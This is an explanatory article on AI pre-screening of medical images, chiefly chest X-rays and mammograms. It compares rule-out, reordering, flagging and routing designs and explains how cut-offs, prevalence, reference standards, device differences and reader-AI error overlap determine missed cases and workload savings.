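# AI pre-screening: filtering and reordering cases before human review

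## What AI can do with a case before a human looks

In AI pre-screening, an AI system acts on a case before any human has looked at it. The case may be a chest X-ray, a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or a photograph of the retina. Depending on its design, the system may report the case as normal so that no human ever reads it, move it up or down the queue, attach a warning to it, or set the number of people who will read it. Most of the research is in radiology. Writers in the field often call all of this "triage", which hides an important difference between systems that take cases away from human readers and systems that never do.

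Suppose that 100 chest X-rays are waiting for a radiologist, and ten of them show something abnormal. The prevalence, meaning the share of cases in a list that have the condition sought, is 10%. This is plausible, since *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1% to 20% for chest X-rays. Without AI, the radiologist reads all 100 in the order they arrived and, barring mistakes, reports "normal" 90 times.

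Hospitals would like to shorten this list because most of the work on it finds nothing and they have too few people to do it. The share that finds nothing is even higher in breast screening. Screening found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024/25, based on the figures in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), so about 99 screens in 100 find no cancer. The UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortfall of more than 2,300 doctors, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes, because demand for complex imaging has been growing by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%.

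Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use AI in some way, but among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters told the College that it had made no difference to their workload. Software that marks suspicious areas doesn't reduce the number of X-rays a radiologist has to read, and it may add marks to check. To reduce the number of readings, a hospital has to let some cases go unread or have one person read cases that two people used to read.

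### Four measures on one list

The AI scores each X-ray for how likely it is to be abnormal, and the hospital picks a cut-off below which a case counts as normal. Suppose 46 of the 100 X-rays fall below it. Of these, 45 really are normal, and one shows a small nodule partly hidden behind the heart.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the cut-off | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Score below the cut-off | 1 | 45 | 46 |
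| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a reader or system calls abnormal, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it calls normal, here 45 out of 90, or 50%. This AI makes no diagnoses, and its 45 false alarms stay on the list for the radiologist, so the low specificity is less of a problem than it would be in a diagnostic test.

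For anyone thinking of leaving the 46 unread, the obvious number to ask for is the negative predictive value, the share of cases called normal that really are normal. It is 45 out of 46, or about 98%. This is less impressive than it looks, because 90% of the list was normal to begin with, and a system that picked X-rays at random would on average be right about 90% of them. The negative predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the AI:

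negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI would be right about 99.8% of the X-rays it labels normal on a list where one in 100 is abnormal, and 95% where one in five is. A hospital therefore cannot use another hospital's figure if the two have different mixes of patients. The AI misses one in ten abnormal X-rays whatever the mix.

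### Removing, reordering, flagging and routing

What becomes of the nodule behind the heart depends on what the hospital lets the AI do with its scores.

| Design | What happens to the list | Does a human see every case? | Can a reader correct the AI's mistake at the time of reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | The AI reports 46 as normal; the radiologist reads 54 | No | Only among the 54 |
| Reordering | The radiologist reads all 100, starting with the 54 | Yes | Yes, but any delay has already happened |
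| Flagging | The radiologist reads all 100, of which 54 carry a flag | Yes | Yes, given a proper look at the unflagged ones |
| Routing | Every image gets one reader or two | Yes | Yes, though sometimes with one reader where there used to be two |

In rule-out, the patient with the nodule gets a normal report. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, also call this design "believe the negative". A case counts as negative if either the AI or the radiologist calls it negative, and the radiologist never receives the cases that the AI has called negative. The radiologist can therefore overturn any of the 45 false alarms but not the one miss. A system that performs rule-out is a filter, and companies already sell such systems. Oxipit describes one for chest X-rays, ChestLink, in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*.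 In September 2026, Vara gained European certification for one that clears mammograms, as reported in The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

The filter also raises the prevalence of abnormal X-rays among those left for the radiologist, from 10% to about 17% (9 of 54). This may affect how well the radiologist reads them, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

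Eye screening for people with diabetes can use the same design. In one model in *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, AI looks at every retinal photograph first, and the clearly negative ones may skip human graders. The roadmap counts this as keeping a human in the loop, but that is true only for the photographs the AI passes on.

Reordering keeps every image in the queue but changes when the radiologist reads it. Without AI, radiologists read images in order of arrival. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models a queue that the AI splits into two classes, with the radiologist reading the AI-positive images, in order of arrival, before the AI-negative ones. If the X-ray with the nodule arrived third, it now waits behind all 54 high-scoring ones. At 20 X-rays an hour, the radiologist gets to it after nearly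 three hours instead of six minutes. That delay hardly matters for a nodule, but it might for a collapsed lung. Reordering systems mostly look for urgent conditions like that, including bleeding in the brain and clots in the arteries of the lung. Moving some patients up moves others down, so a patient with an urgent problem that the AI misses can end up worse off than with no AI at all.

Under the US regulation on triage and notification software in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, these devices do not remove cases from a reading queue or point to a location in the image. They run in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every case.

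Flagging adds information to cases without changing their order. The flag may be a box around part of the lung, a score, or a colored symbol beside the patient's name. The eCFR has a separate category for software that marks parts of an image, and describes this software as not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review or to be used for triage. The nodule gets no flag, but the radiologist has the whole X-ray on the screen and may well find it anyway. The effect of flagging depends largely on how the reader treats unflagged images and the unflagged parts of images. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three approaches, including a "first-reader" approach in which the AI analyzes the images first and the radiologist then reviews the candidates it has picked out. A radiologist who looked only at those candidates would leave the rest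 of each image unread, which is rule-out applied to parts of an image instead of whole images.

Routing makes sense only where more than one person would otherwise read each case, and the main example is breast screening. Many European programs use double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third reader may arbitrate or the two may discuss the case until they agree, according to the European Commission's guideline on double reading. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads alone. If the 100 images were mammograms, double reading would take 200 readings before any arbitration. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, object that double reading doubles the labor even though the vast majority of examinations turn out negative.

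An AI can decide which cases get a second human reading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the design of the Swedish MASAI trial, in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, then 100 mammograms need 110 readings. A woman with cancer whose mammogram scores 4 still has it read by one radiologist, who can spot the cancer, but not by a second who might catch what the first one missed.

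### When the AI alone recalls

A woman who is recalled is called back for further tests and does not yet have a diagnosis. The UK's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes these tests as the second of two stages of screening. This stage, called assessment, consists of more imaging, a clinical examination and, if needed, a needle biopsy. In England in 2023–24, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*, 68,664 women went on to further checks and 16,677 of them, about one in four, had cancer. Out of 100 women on an ordinary screening list, three or four are recalled and about one has cancer.

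An AI can also recall patients without a human reading the case, which Mastrianni and colleagues call rule-in, or "believe the positive". Some schemes combine this with rule-out. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include in their review, mammograms scoring below 5 counted as normal, those above 9.989 led straight to recall, and two radiologists read everything in between. The MASAI trial used a milder version of rule-in for the 1% of women with the highest scores. A radiologist read their mammograms and recalled the women unless there was an obvious false positive.

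In a full rule-in scheme, nobody reads the highest-scoring mammograms, just as nobody reads the lowest-scoring ones under rule-out. If the AI wrongly recalls a woman, doctors can establish at assessment that she is healthy, though she will have some worry and perhaps a biopsy. Wrongly clearing a woman is harder to correct, because she gets a normal result and nobody has a reason to look again until she has symptoms or her next screening.

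### Designs in which the human judges first

In the designs so far, the AI acts before the human. Others ask the human to commit to a judgment first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both kinds with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. In the one-step version, the AI's answers appeared together with the image. In the two-step version, the radiologist had to record a provisional diagnosis before clicking a button to reveal the AI's answers, and could then revise it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a similar "safety-net" design for screening programs, in which the AI comes in after two radiologists have finished their readings. If both radiologists would send the woman home but the AI flags her mammogram as suspicious, an arbitrator takes a final look.

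The main worry behind these designs is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Radiology staff who took part in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) preferred doctors to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, partly so that the AI would not interfere with the reading and partly so that doctors would keep developing the skill. Reordering can cause anchoring even when no answer is shown, because a radiologist who knows how the queue works can guess why a case is at the top. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that being alerted this way deprives trainees of a blinded first look.

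When reviewers make a judgment before seeing the AI's, it is also possible to measure how much the AI influenced them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) treats a pathologist's final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's initial estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate shows how far its advice pulled the final one, and it can't be calculated without an initial estimate.

Human-first designs cannot spare people the first reading, because a human has to read every case in full before the AI contributes anything. Hospitals can use different designs for different purposes. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, whose proposals appear in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, suggest that a trauma center might let AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching residents. They also allow for a screening system that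 clears normal results and passes on only the abnormal ones.

In that last arrangement, rule-out, no human judges the removed cases, so nobody can disagree with the AI about the 46 X-rays. The nodule is found if the patient falls ill, has another scan for a different reason, or is in a sample that the hospital checks.

Breast screening programs track interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. *Breast screening*, the UK government's guidance for screening services, puts the number in England at about 3 for every 1,000 women screened. In about 80% of these cases the earlier mammogram shows no visible cancer, in 13% the signs are so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have detected them. An interval cancer in a woman cleared by an AI filter would therefore not by itself prove that the AI had missed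 anything. To find out, at least two reviewers have to examine the earlier mammogram independently, without seeing the images taken at diagnosis, and this could be the first time a radiologist has looked at it.

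## Setting the cut-off and counting the missed cases

A hospital that lets AI clear cases needs to know in advance how many abnormal ones the AI will clear by mistake. That number depends on the cut-off, on what the hospital counts as normal, and on who makes the final decision on whether a case is normal.

### What counts as normal

Radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. An X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Some researchers reserve the word "normal" for X-rays with no finding at all, however old or harmless, and call an X-ray with only minor findings "unremarkable". Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose which definition they used.

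The choice makes a large difference to the reported miss rate. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran a commercial AI system on 1,670 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted the same X-rays into five grades:

- normal (479)
- clinically irrelevant findings, such as a medical device (332)
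- clinically relevant findings, such as an enlarged heart (339)
- urgent findings, such as a mass (501)
- critical findings, such as a collapsed lung (19)

The AI scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted an X-ray as normal if its highest score was below a cut-off. They tried the manufacturer's default cut-off, which is meant for finding abnormalities, and a more cautious one. They counted 753 X-rays as normal with the default cut-off and 314 with the cautious one.

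| What counts as abnormal | Abnormal X-rays | Missed at the cautious cut-off | Missed at the default cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 1,191 | 60 (5.0%) | 311 (26.1%) |
| Anything clinically relevant or worse | 859 | 15 (1.7%) | 109 (12.7%) |
| Anything urgent or critical | 520 | 4 (0.8%) | 28 (5.4%) |

At the cautious cut-off, the AI cleared 314 X-rays and missed either 5% or less than 1% of abnormal X-rays, depending on which findings count. The negative predictive value also varies, and is 81% (254 of 314) if any finding counts. The paper's headline figure of 98% (254 of 258) leaves out the 56 cleared X-rays with milder findings, so it does not mean that 98 of every 100 cleared X-rays had nothing on them.

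A looser definition of normal makes a filter look safer but less efficient. The AI cleared 53% of the X-rays with no finding, 37% of those with nothing clinically relevant and 27% of those with nothing urgent. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs sensitivity and specificity measured under the same definition. "Nothing urgent" may be good enough for reordering, where a radiologist still reads every X-ray, but it is a poor basis for rule-out because a patient with an enlarged heart would get a normal report.

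### Who decides the true answer

Schalekamp and colleagues settled each grade by a majority vote of three radiologists, who could see the original report but not CT scans or the patient's other X-rays. At the cautious cut-off, the AI missed four urgent cases. All three radiologists had graded one of these as urgent, a mass at the root of the left lung that CT confirmed. Only two of the three had graded each of the other cases as urgent, and one of those cases was a nodule that CT had already shown to be stable and probably a lymph node. If the researchers had required a unanimous vote, they would have counted one missed urgent case instead of four.

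Disagreement like this is common. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, radiologists looked for six findings on about 1,100 chest X-rays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between individual readers was 0.51 for fractures and only 0.18 for nodules. Panels of three agreed with each other better, but the improvement depended on how they combined their opinions. For fractures, agreement between panels was 0.64 by majority vote and 0.75 when each panel used its most sensitive reader's answer. For nodules, majority vote produced better agreement (0.37) than the most sensitive reader's answer (0.28). A miss rate for nodules therefore depends heavily on which radiologists decide which X-rays show nodules.

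In breast screening, a biopsy can settle whether a recalled woman has cancer. Women who aren't recalled usually don't have one, so researchers wait to see who is diagnosed later, and the length of the wait changes the result. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) calculated Swedish radiologists' sensitivity from the same readings at four lengths of follow-up: 93% at 12 months, 73% at 24, 54% at 36 and 33% at 48. The radiologists found most of the cancers diagnosed within a year of screening, so a short follow-up makes radiologists look better than AI. Schurz and colleagues concluded that three years is the shortest follow-up that avoids this bias.

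Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women in the UK, with 39 months of follow-up. Of the 2,001 cancers, 876 were found at the original screening, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next screening. The AI flagged 91% of the first group and 25% of each of the other two, or 54% overall. The first human reader flagged 44% overall. Both AI figures are useful for planning a filter, because the 91% shows how much of what screening finds today the AI would also flag, and the 54% includes cancers that today's readers miss, some of which may not have been visible yet.

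### Which error matters more

Raising the cut-off removes more cases from human review but also misses more disease. To choose a cut-off, a screening program has to decide how many healthy women must be spared a recall to make up for one missed cancer.

Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, mostly researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, express this as a ratio:

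relative utility = (value of finding a cancer − value of missing it) ÷ (value of clearing a healthy woman − value of recalling her)

For the United States they use an earlier estimate of 162, meaning that finding one cancer is worth as much as correctly clearing 162 healthy women. The estimate assumes that experienced radiologists already strike the right balance, and is based on the number of extra false recalls they accept to find one more cancer. It describes what American radiologists do, which may differ from what women would want. Fan and colleagues used a similar method to arrive at 111 for European double reading.

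We can apply the European ratio to Norwegian data. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, an AI scored 122,969 past examinations from 1 to 10. Without AI, the program had recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.61%. If the AI had cleared everyone scoring 1 to 5, radiologists would have had half as much to read, and the program would have recalled 2.6% of women and found cancer in 0.60%. Clearing everyone scoring 1 to 9 would have lowered these rates to 1.2% and 0.53%.

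Per 10,000 women, the lower cut-off misses about one additional cancer and spares 59 healthy women a recall. If one missed cancer counts as much as 111 unnecessary recalls, that is a small net loss. The higher cut-off misses eight additional cancers and spares 192 women, a much larger net loss. The figure of one cancer is approximate because the rates are rounded. The ratio also leaves out radiologists' time, and saving that time is the reason for having a filter. A program that chose the lower cut-off would be accepting about one more missed cancer per 10,000 women in order to halve its reading.

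Researchers often avoid the question by using the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The index still weights missed cases against false alarms, because it counts a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of specificity, however many people each represents. Where 0.6% of women have cancer, one missed cancer counts as much as 166 false alarms, which happens to be close to the American ratio. On a list of chest X-rays where 70% are abnormal, one missed abnormality counts as less than half a false alarm, which few radiologists would accept. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* instead uses net benefit, for which the user must state how many false positives one true positive is worth.

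A filter's false alarms go only to a radiologist, so its cut-off should be well below that of an AI that recalls women by itself.

### What a cut-off does to 10,000 cases

Besides the negative predictive value, the sensitivity and specificity at a given cut-off determine how many cases the filter removes and how common the condition is among those left. With p for prevalence:

share removed = (1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)

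prevalence in the remaining list = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The table gives all three figures for two filters. The prevalence, sensitivity and specificity are illustrative and do not describe any particular product.

| Per 10,000 cases | Breast screening | Hospital chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.6% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 99% |
| Specificity | 65% | 45% |
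| Normal cases removed | 6,461 of 9,940 | 1,350 of 3,000 |
| Abnormal cases removed | 1.8 of 60 | 70 of 7,000 |
| All cases removed | 6,463 | 1,420 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.97% | 95.1% |
| Prevalence in the remaining list | 1.6% | 80.8% |

The chest filter is more sensitive than the mammogram filter, missing a third as large a share of abnormal cases, but it misses 39 times as many in total because there are 117 times as many to find. It also removes far fewer cases overall, so about one in 20 of the X-rays it removes is abnormal, compared with about one in 3,600 of the mammograms. To match the mammogram rate with the same specificity, the chest filter would need a sensitivity of about 99.995%.

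The 70 missed X-rays vary in seriousness, so they are not equivalent to 70 cancers. If they divided up in the same way as the misses at Schalekamp and colleagues' cautious cut-off, about 52 would have clinically irrelevant findings, 13 would have relevant ones and five would be urgent. Whether to worry about all 70 errors or only the five urgent ones depends on the definition of normal.

The saving in work also depends on prevalence. Mastrianni and colleagues note that when a disease is very rare, the share of patients removed is roughly equal to the specificity. The breast filter, for example, has a specificity of 65% and removes 64.6% of cases. The chest filter recognizes 45% of normal X-rays but removes only 14% of the list, because most of the X-rays on it are abnormal. If a vendor advertises that a product "identifies half of all normal X-rays", the saving could therefore be large in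 a clinic where most patients are healthy and small in a hospital.

### Why a cut-off may fail somewhere else

The mix of patients affects how much work a filter saves as well as its negative predictive value. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* covers two centers, one where 69.5% of reports were normal and one where 50.6% were. The chest filter from the table would remove 32% of X-rays at the first center and 23% at the second. About 1.0% of the removed X-rays would be abnormal at the first and 2.1% at the second.

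These figures assume the same sensitivity at both centers, which is unlikely. Nodules or masses appeared in 9% of the abnormal reports at the first center and 25% at the second, perhaps because doctors referred different kinds of patients. An AI that is weak on nodules would miss more at the second center, and the formulas can't predict by how much.

The share of cancers a cut-off misses also depends on the X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one AI to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used machines from three manufacturers. They used the Youden index to choose a single cut-off of 23 out of 100. At that cut-off, the AI flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines, with a sensitivity of 90.5%, and 5.0% of those from Philips machines, with a sensitivity of 65.7%. As a filter,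 it would have removed 95% of the Philips mammograms and missed about a third of the cancers in that group.

The best cut-offs for each machine were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Lowering the cut-off to 16 raised sensitivity on the Philips machine only to 77%, so it only partly solved the problem. The Philips figures are imprecise because only 35 women screened on that machine had cancer. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images.

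The three AI systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did better on Philips images than on GE ones, so a hospital can't simply avoid Philips machines. When the researchers set the cut-off on Philips images and used it on GE images, cancer detection fell by 13% to 33%, depending on the system. Setting it on GE images and using it on Philips images raised detection by 11% to 33% but increased false positives by 63% to 442%. A cut-off set only on women in their forties also more than doubled false positives when the researchers applied it to all ages.

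A cut-off can also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using data from around 2016, then ran the AI in the background at two London screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers had to reset the cut-off. The likely causes included newer machines and changes in the patients and the readers' habits.

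Staff soon notice when an AI recalls too many women. But if a filter's scores drifted downward, staff would at first see only a shorter list of cases to read, and a busy department might well welcome that.

### Removing only the cases on which the AI is certain

The AI can instead handle only the cases it classifies with high confidence and leave the rest to radiologists. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tried an early version on German mammograms, using two cut-offs. The AI cleared mammograms that scored below the lower cut-off and warned the radiologist about those above the upper one. It left those in between to the radiologist without giving an assessment.

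The AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations at two screening sites it had not seen in training. Together, the AI and a radiologist had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher and a specificity 1.0 point higher than a single radiologist working alone. The AI deciding every case alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures. The study was a simulation that assumed radiologists always accepted the AI's warnings, and it was funded by Vara, which sells screening AI. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so any that both radiologists had missed were not counted.

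Leibig and colleagues took a very high or very low score as a sign of confidence. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands objects that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the score is not always a good guide to how reliable a prediction is. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a hybrid strategy that she and her colleagues developed, in which the AI produces a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the AI clears or recalls the woman by itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

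The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 Dutch screening examinations and tested the strategy on the other half. The AI's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations, which reduced the radiologists' workload by the same share. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9 with ordinary double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7. The AI would have missed only one cancer that screening had found, an early one on which the two original radiologists had disagreed.

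Unlike an ordinary filter, this strategy does not raise the prevalence of cancer in the remaining list. Cancer was present in 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 certain ones, because the AI removes obvious cancers as well as obvious normals. The remaining list may still be harder to read. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that Verboom found radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in that group.

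About 19% of the recalls would come from the AI alone. Verboom suggests that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to check those too, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. This would add little work, because 19% of 23.6 recalls per 1,000 examinations is between four and five. But it would not satisfy women who want a human reading, since the AI clears nearly all of the 38%.

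Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the method should work in many other countries, although the numbers would probably not be exactly the same. A program adopting it would have to set thresholds for both probability and uncertainty, and test them on its own machines. If a machine lowers every score, as the Philips one did in Switzerland, an AI whose confidence is calculated from the score alone could label a cancer as normal with high confidence.

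## Predicting how filter and reader perform together

The cut-off determines which cases a filter removes, but patients' results depend on the filter and the radiologist together. Under the "believe the negative" rule, a case counts as positive only if the AI passes it on and the radiologist then calls it positive. A hospital can't predict how well the two will perform together just from how well each performs alone, because that also depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

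Suppose a radiologist reading alone finds cancer in 80 of 100 women who have it, and an AI filter clears 10 of the 100, so the radiologist never sees their scans. Together they find 80 cancers if the radiologist would have missed all 10 anyway, and 70 if the radiologist would have found all 10. They can't find more than 80, because the filter only removes cases from the radiologist's list. Now suppose the radiologist alone would recall 10 of 100 healthy women. Adding the filter may reduce that number but can't increase it, because only the radiologist recalls anyone.

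So if the radiologist judges each remaining case exactly as before, a filter can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, or leave them unchanged.

### Misses that cost nothing

Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, tested a filter by retrospective simulation. They ran the AI on mammograms that radiologists had already read, changed the result to negative if the AI's score fell below the cut-off, and kept the radiologists' original decisions for the rest. They reported absolute sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers that the AI passes on to radiologists, and relative sensitivity, which is the same share among only the cancers that radiologists had originally found.

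At Washington University in St. Louis, 101 of 11,592 mammograms came from women with cancer, and radiologists had found 95 of these cancers. The AI cleared three of the 101, all of which the radiologists had missed. It therefore kept 97% of all the cancers (its absolute sensitivity) and 100% of those the radiologists had found (its relative sensitivity). The filter would have cut reading by 41.6% and false-positive recalls by 31.1%. With a higher cut-off, the AI cleared five cancers, including two that the radiologists had found.

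The relative sensitivity of 100% was estimated from only 95 cancers, so its 95% confidence interval extends down to 96.2%. Most of the researchers worked for or held shares in Whiterabbit.ai, which has a stake in the technology.

### ROC curves

A radiologist could also lower sensitivity and raise specificity without any AI, by recalling fewer women. To see whether a filter does better, we need to know what sensitivity and specificity the radiologist would have at different recall rates.

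Every reader has a criterion, meaning how much evidence he or she demands before calling a case abnormal. Suppose a radiologist rates how suspicious each mammogram looks from 0 to 100 and recalls every woman whose rating reaches the criterion. With made-up figures, the results might be:

| Criterion | Women with cancer recalled (sensitivity) | Healthy women recalled (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
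| 70 | 65% | 4% |
| 50 | 80% | 10% |
| 30 | 90% | 20% |

The false positive rate is 1 − specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible criterion. A radiologist who becomes stricter moves down and to the left along the curve, while a more skilled radiologist has a higher curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1.

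Suppose this radiologist uses a criterion of 50, and a filter changes the result from 80% sensitivity and 10% false positives to 76% and 5%. Without the filter, the radiologist could reach 5% false positives by using a stricter criterion, but would then find only about 68% of cancers. The result with the filter lies above the radiologist's own curve, so it is an improvement. If sensitivity had fallen to 60% instead, the hospital would have done better to ask for a stricter criterion, although that would not have reduced the number of cases to read.

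The filter and the radiologist together have their own ROC curve, which ends before the point where every woman is recalled. If the AI clears half of the healthy women and 10% of those with cancer, a radiologist who recalled everyone on the remaining list would recall only half of the healthy women and 90% of those with cancer.

### Agreeing on cancers and disagreeing on healthy women

The height of the combined curve depends partly on how much the AI and the radiologist agree. The next table uses the radiologist from the opening example and an AI that clears 10 of 100 women with cancer and 50 of 100 healthy women.

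| Agreement between AI and radiologist | Cancers found, out of 100 | False recalls, out of 100 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 80 | 10 |
| No more than chance | 72 | 5 |
| As little as possible | 70 | 0 |

Agreement between the AI and the radiologist on cancers is good for a filter, because the AI then clears cancers that the radiologist would have missed anyway. Agreement on healthy women is bad, because when a healthy breast looks suspicious to both, the AI passes the case on and the radiologist recalls the woman. The ideal filter would combine the 80 in the top row with the 0 in the bottom row.

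Mastrianni and colleagues proved that this holds for whole ROC curves. Their proof uses copulas, which are functions that join two separate distributions of scores into a joint one. Among women with cancer, let u be the share whom the radiologist rates below the criterion and v the share whom the AI scores below its cut-off. The copula C(u, v) is the share who fall below both, meaning the cancers that both would miss. Then:

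combined sensitivity = 1 − u − v + C(u, v)

The last term corrects for subtracting the shared misses twice. In the example, u is 0.2 and v is 0.1. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, C is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the combined sensitivity is 72%. If the radiologist would miss everything that the AI misses, C is 0.1 and the combined sensitivity is 80%.

For healthy women, the same formula gives the combined false positive rate, where u and v are the shares whom the radiologist and the AI would each clear. In both groups, the correlation between the two sets of scores affects only C, which grows with it. A higher correlation among women with cancer therefore raises sensitivity at every criterion without changing the false positive rate, so the combined curve rises. Among healthy women, a higher correlation raises only the false positive rate, so the curve gets worse. Mastrianni and colleagues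 proved this for four standard types of copula and for any other type in which C rises steadily with the correlation.

Both effects reverse for rule-in, where the AI helps by recalling women whose cancer the radiologist would have missed. Here the AI should find different cancers from the radiologist but raise false alarms on the same healthy women.

Radiologists and AI tend to find the same cancers difficult. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this a partly shared blind spot. This is a weakness in an AI used as a second reader or a safety net, but it limits the harm done by a filter. A hospital choosing between two filters with the same sensitivity and specificity should prefer the one whose missed cancers overlap more with those its radiologists miss. It may have to measure this itself by running both filters on cases its radiologists have already read, because current reporting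 standards do not seem to require developers to publish how much a filter's errors overlap with radiologists' errors.

### Why multiplying the two sensitivities misleads

Without such paired data, the easy option is to assume that the AI and the reader err independently. Obuchowski and Bullen (2019), in *Statistical considerations for testing an AI algorithm used for prescreening*, do so for a filter for lung cancer CT scans:

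combined sensitivity = AI sensitivity × reader sensitivity

combined specificity = AI specificity + (1 − AI specificity) × reader specificity

In one example, the readers have a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 73.4%, and the AI's developers estimated its sensitivity at 94% and its specificity at 30%. Assuming that the AI and the readers make errors independently, the formulas give a combined sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 81%. This sensitivity is very close to the worst case, because the same starting figures allow anything from 87.8%, if the AI and the reader never miss the same cancer, to 93.8%, if their misses overlap completely.

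For healthy people, assuming that errors are independent has the opposite effect, making a filter look better than it is. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on 1,299 people without bowel cancer who took the same stool test twice. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of them, or 9.9%. If doctors acted only on two positive results, independent errors would lead to about 13 false alarms, but 63 people tested positive both times. The correlation between the two tests in this group was 0.48, much higher than Mastrianni and colleagues found between AI and radiologists, so assuming independence should cause a smaller error for a mammogram filter.

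### A weaker AI and a stronger one

Mastrianni and colleagues tested their theory on existing mammograms. One set, from Emory University's EMBED collection, had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The AI, which had come second in a public competition, performed worse than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.85. The correlation between AI scores and radiologists' assessments was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for those without.

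| EMBED | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| AI alone | 85% | 50% |
| Both, if their errors were independent | 64.9% | 88.4% |
| Both, in the simulation | 69.7% | 88.2% |

The AI missed 15% of the cancers, but sensitivity fell by only 6.6 percentage points because the radiologists had also missed more than half of those cancers. If the AI's misses had been independent of the radiologists', sensitivity would have fallen by 11.4 points. Assuming independence gave an almost exact prediction for specificity, as we would expect with a correlation of only 0.09.

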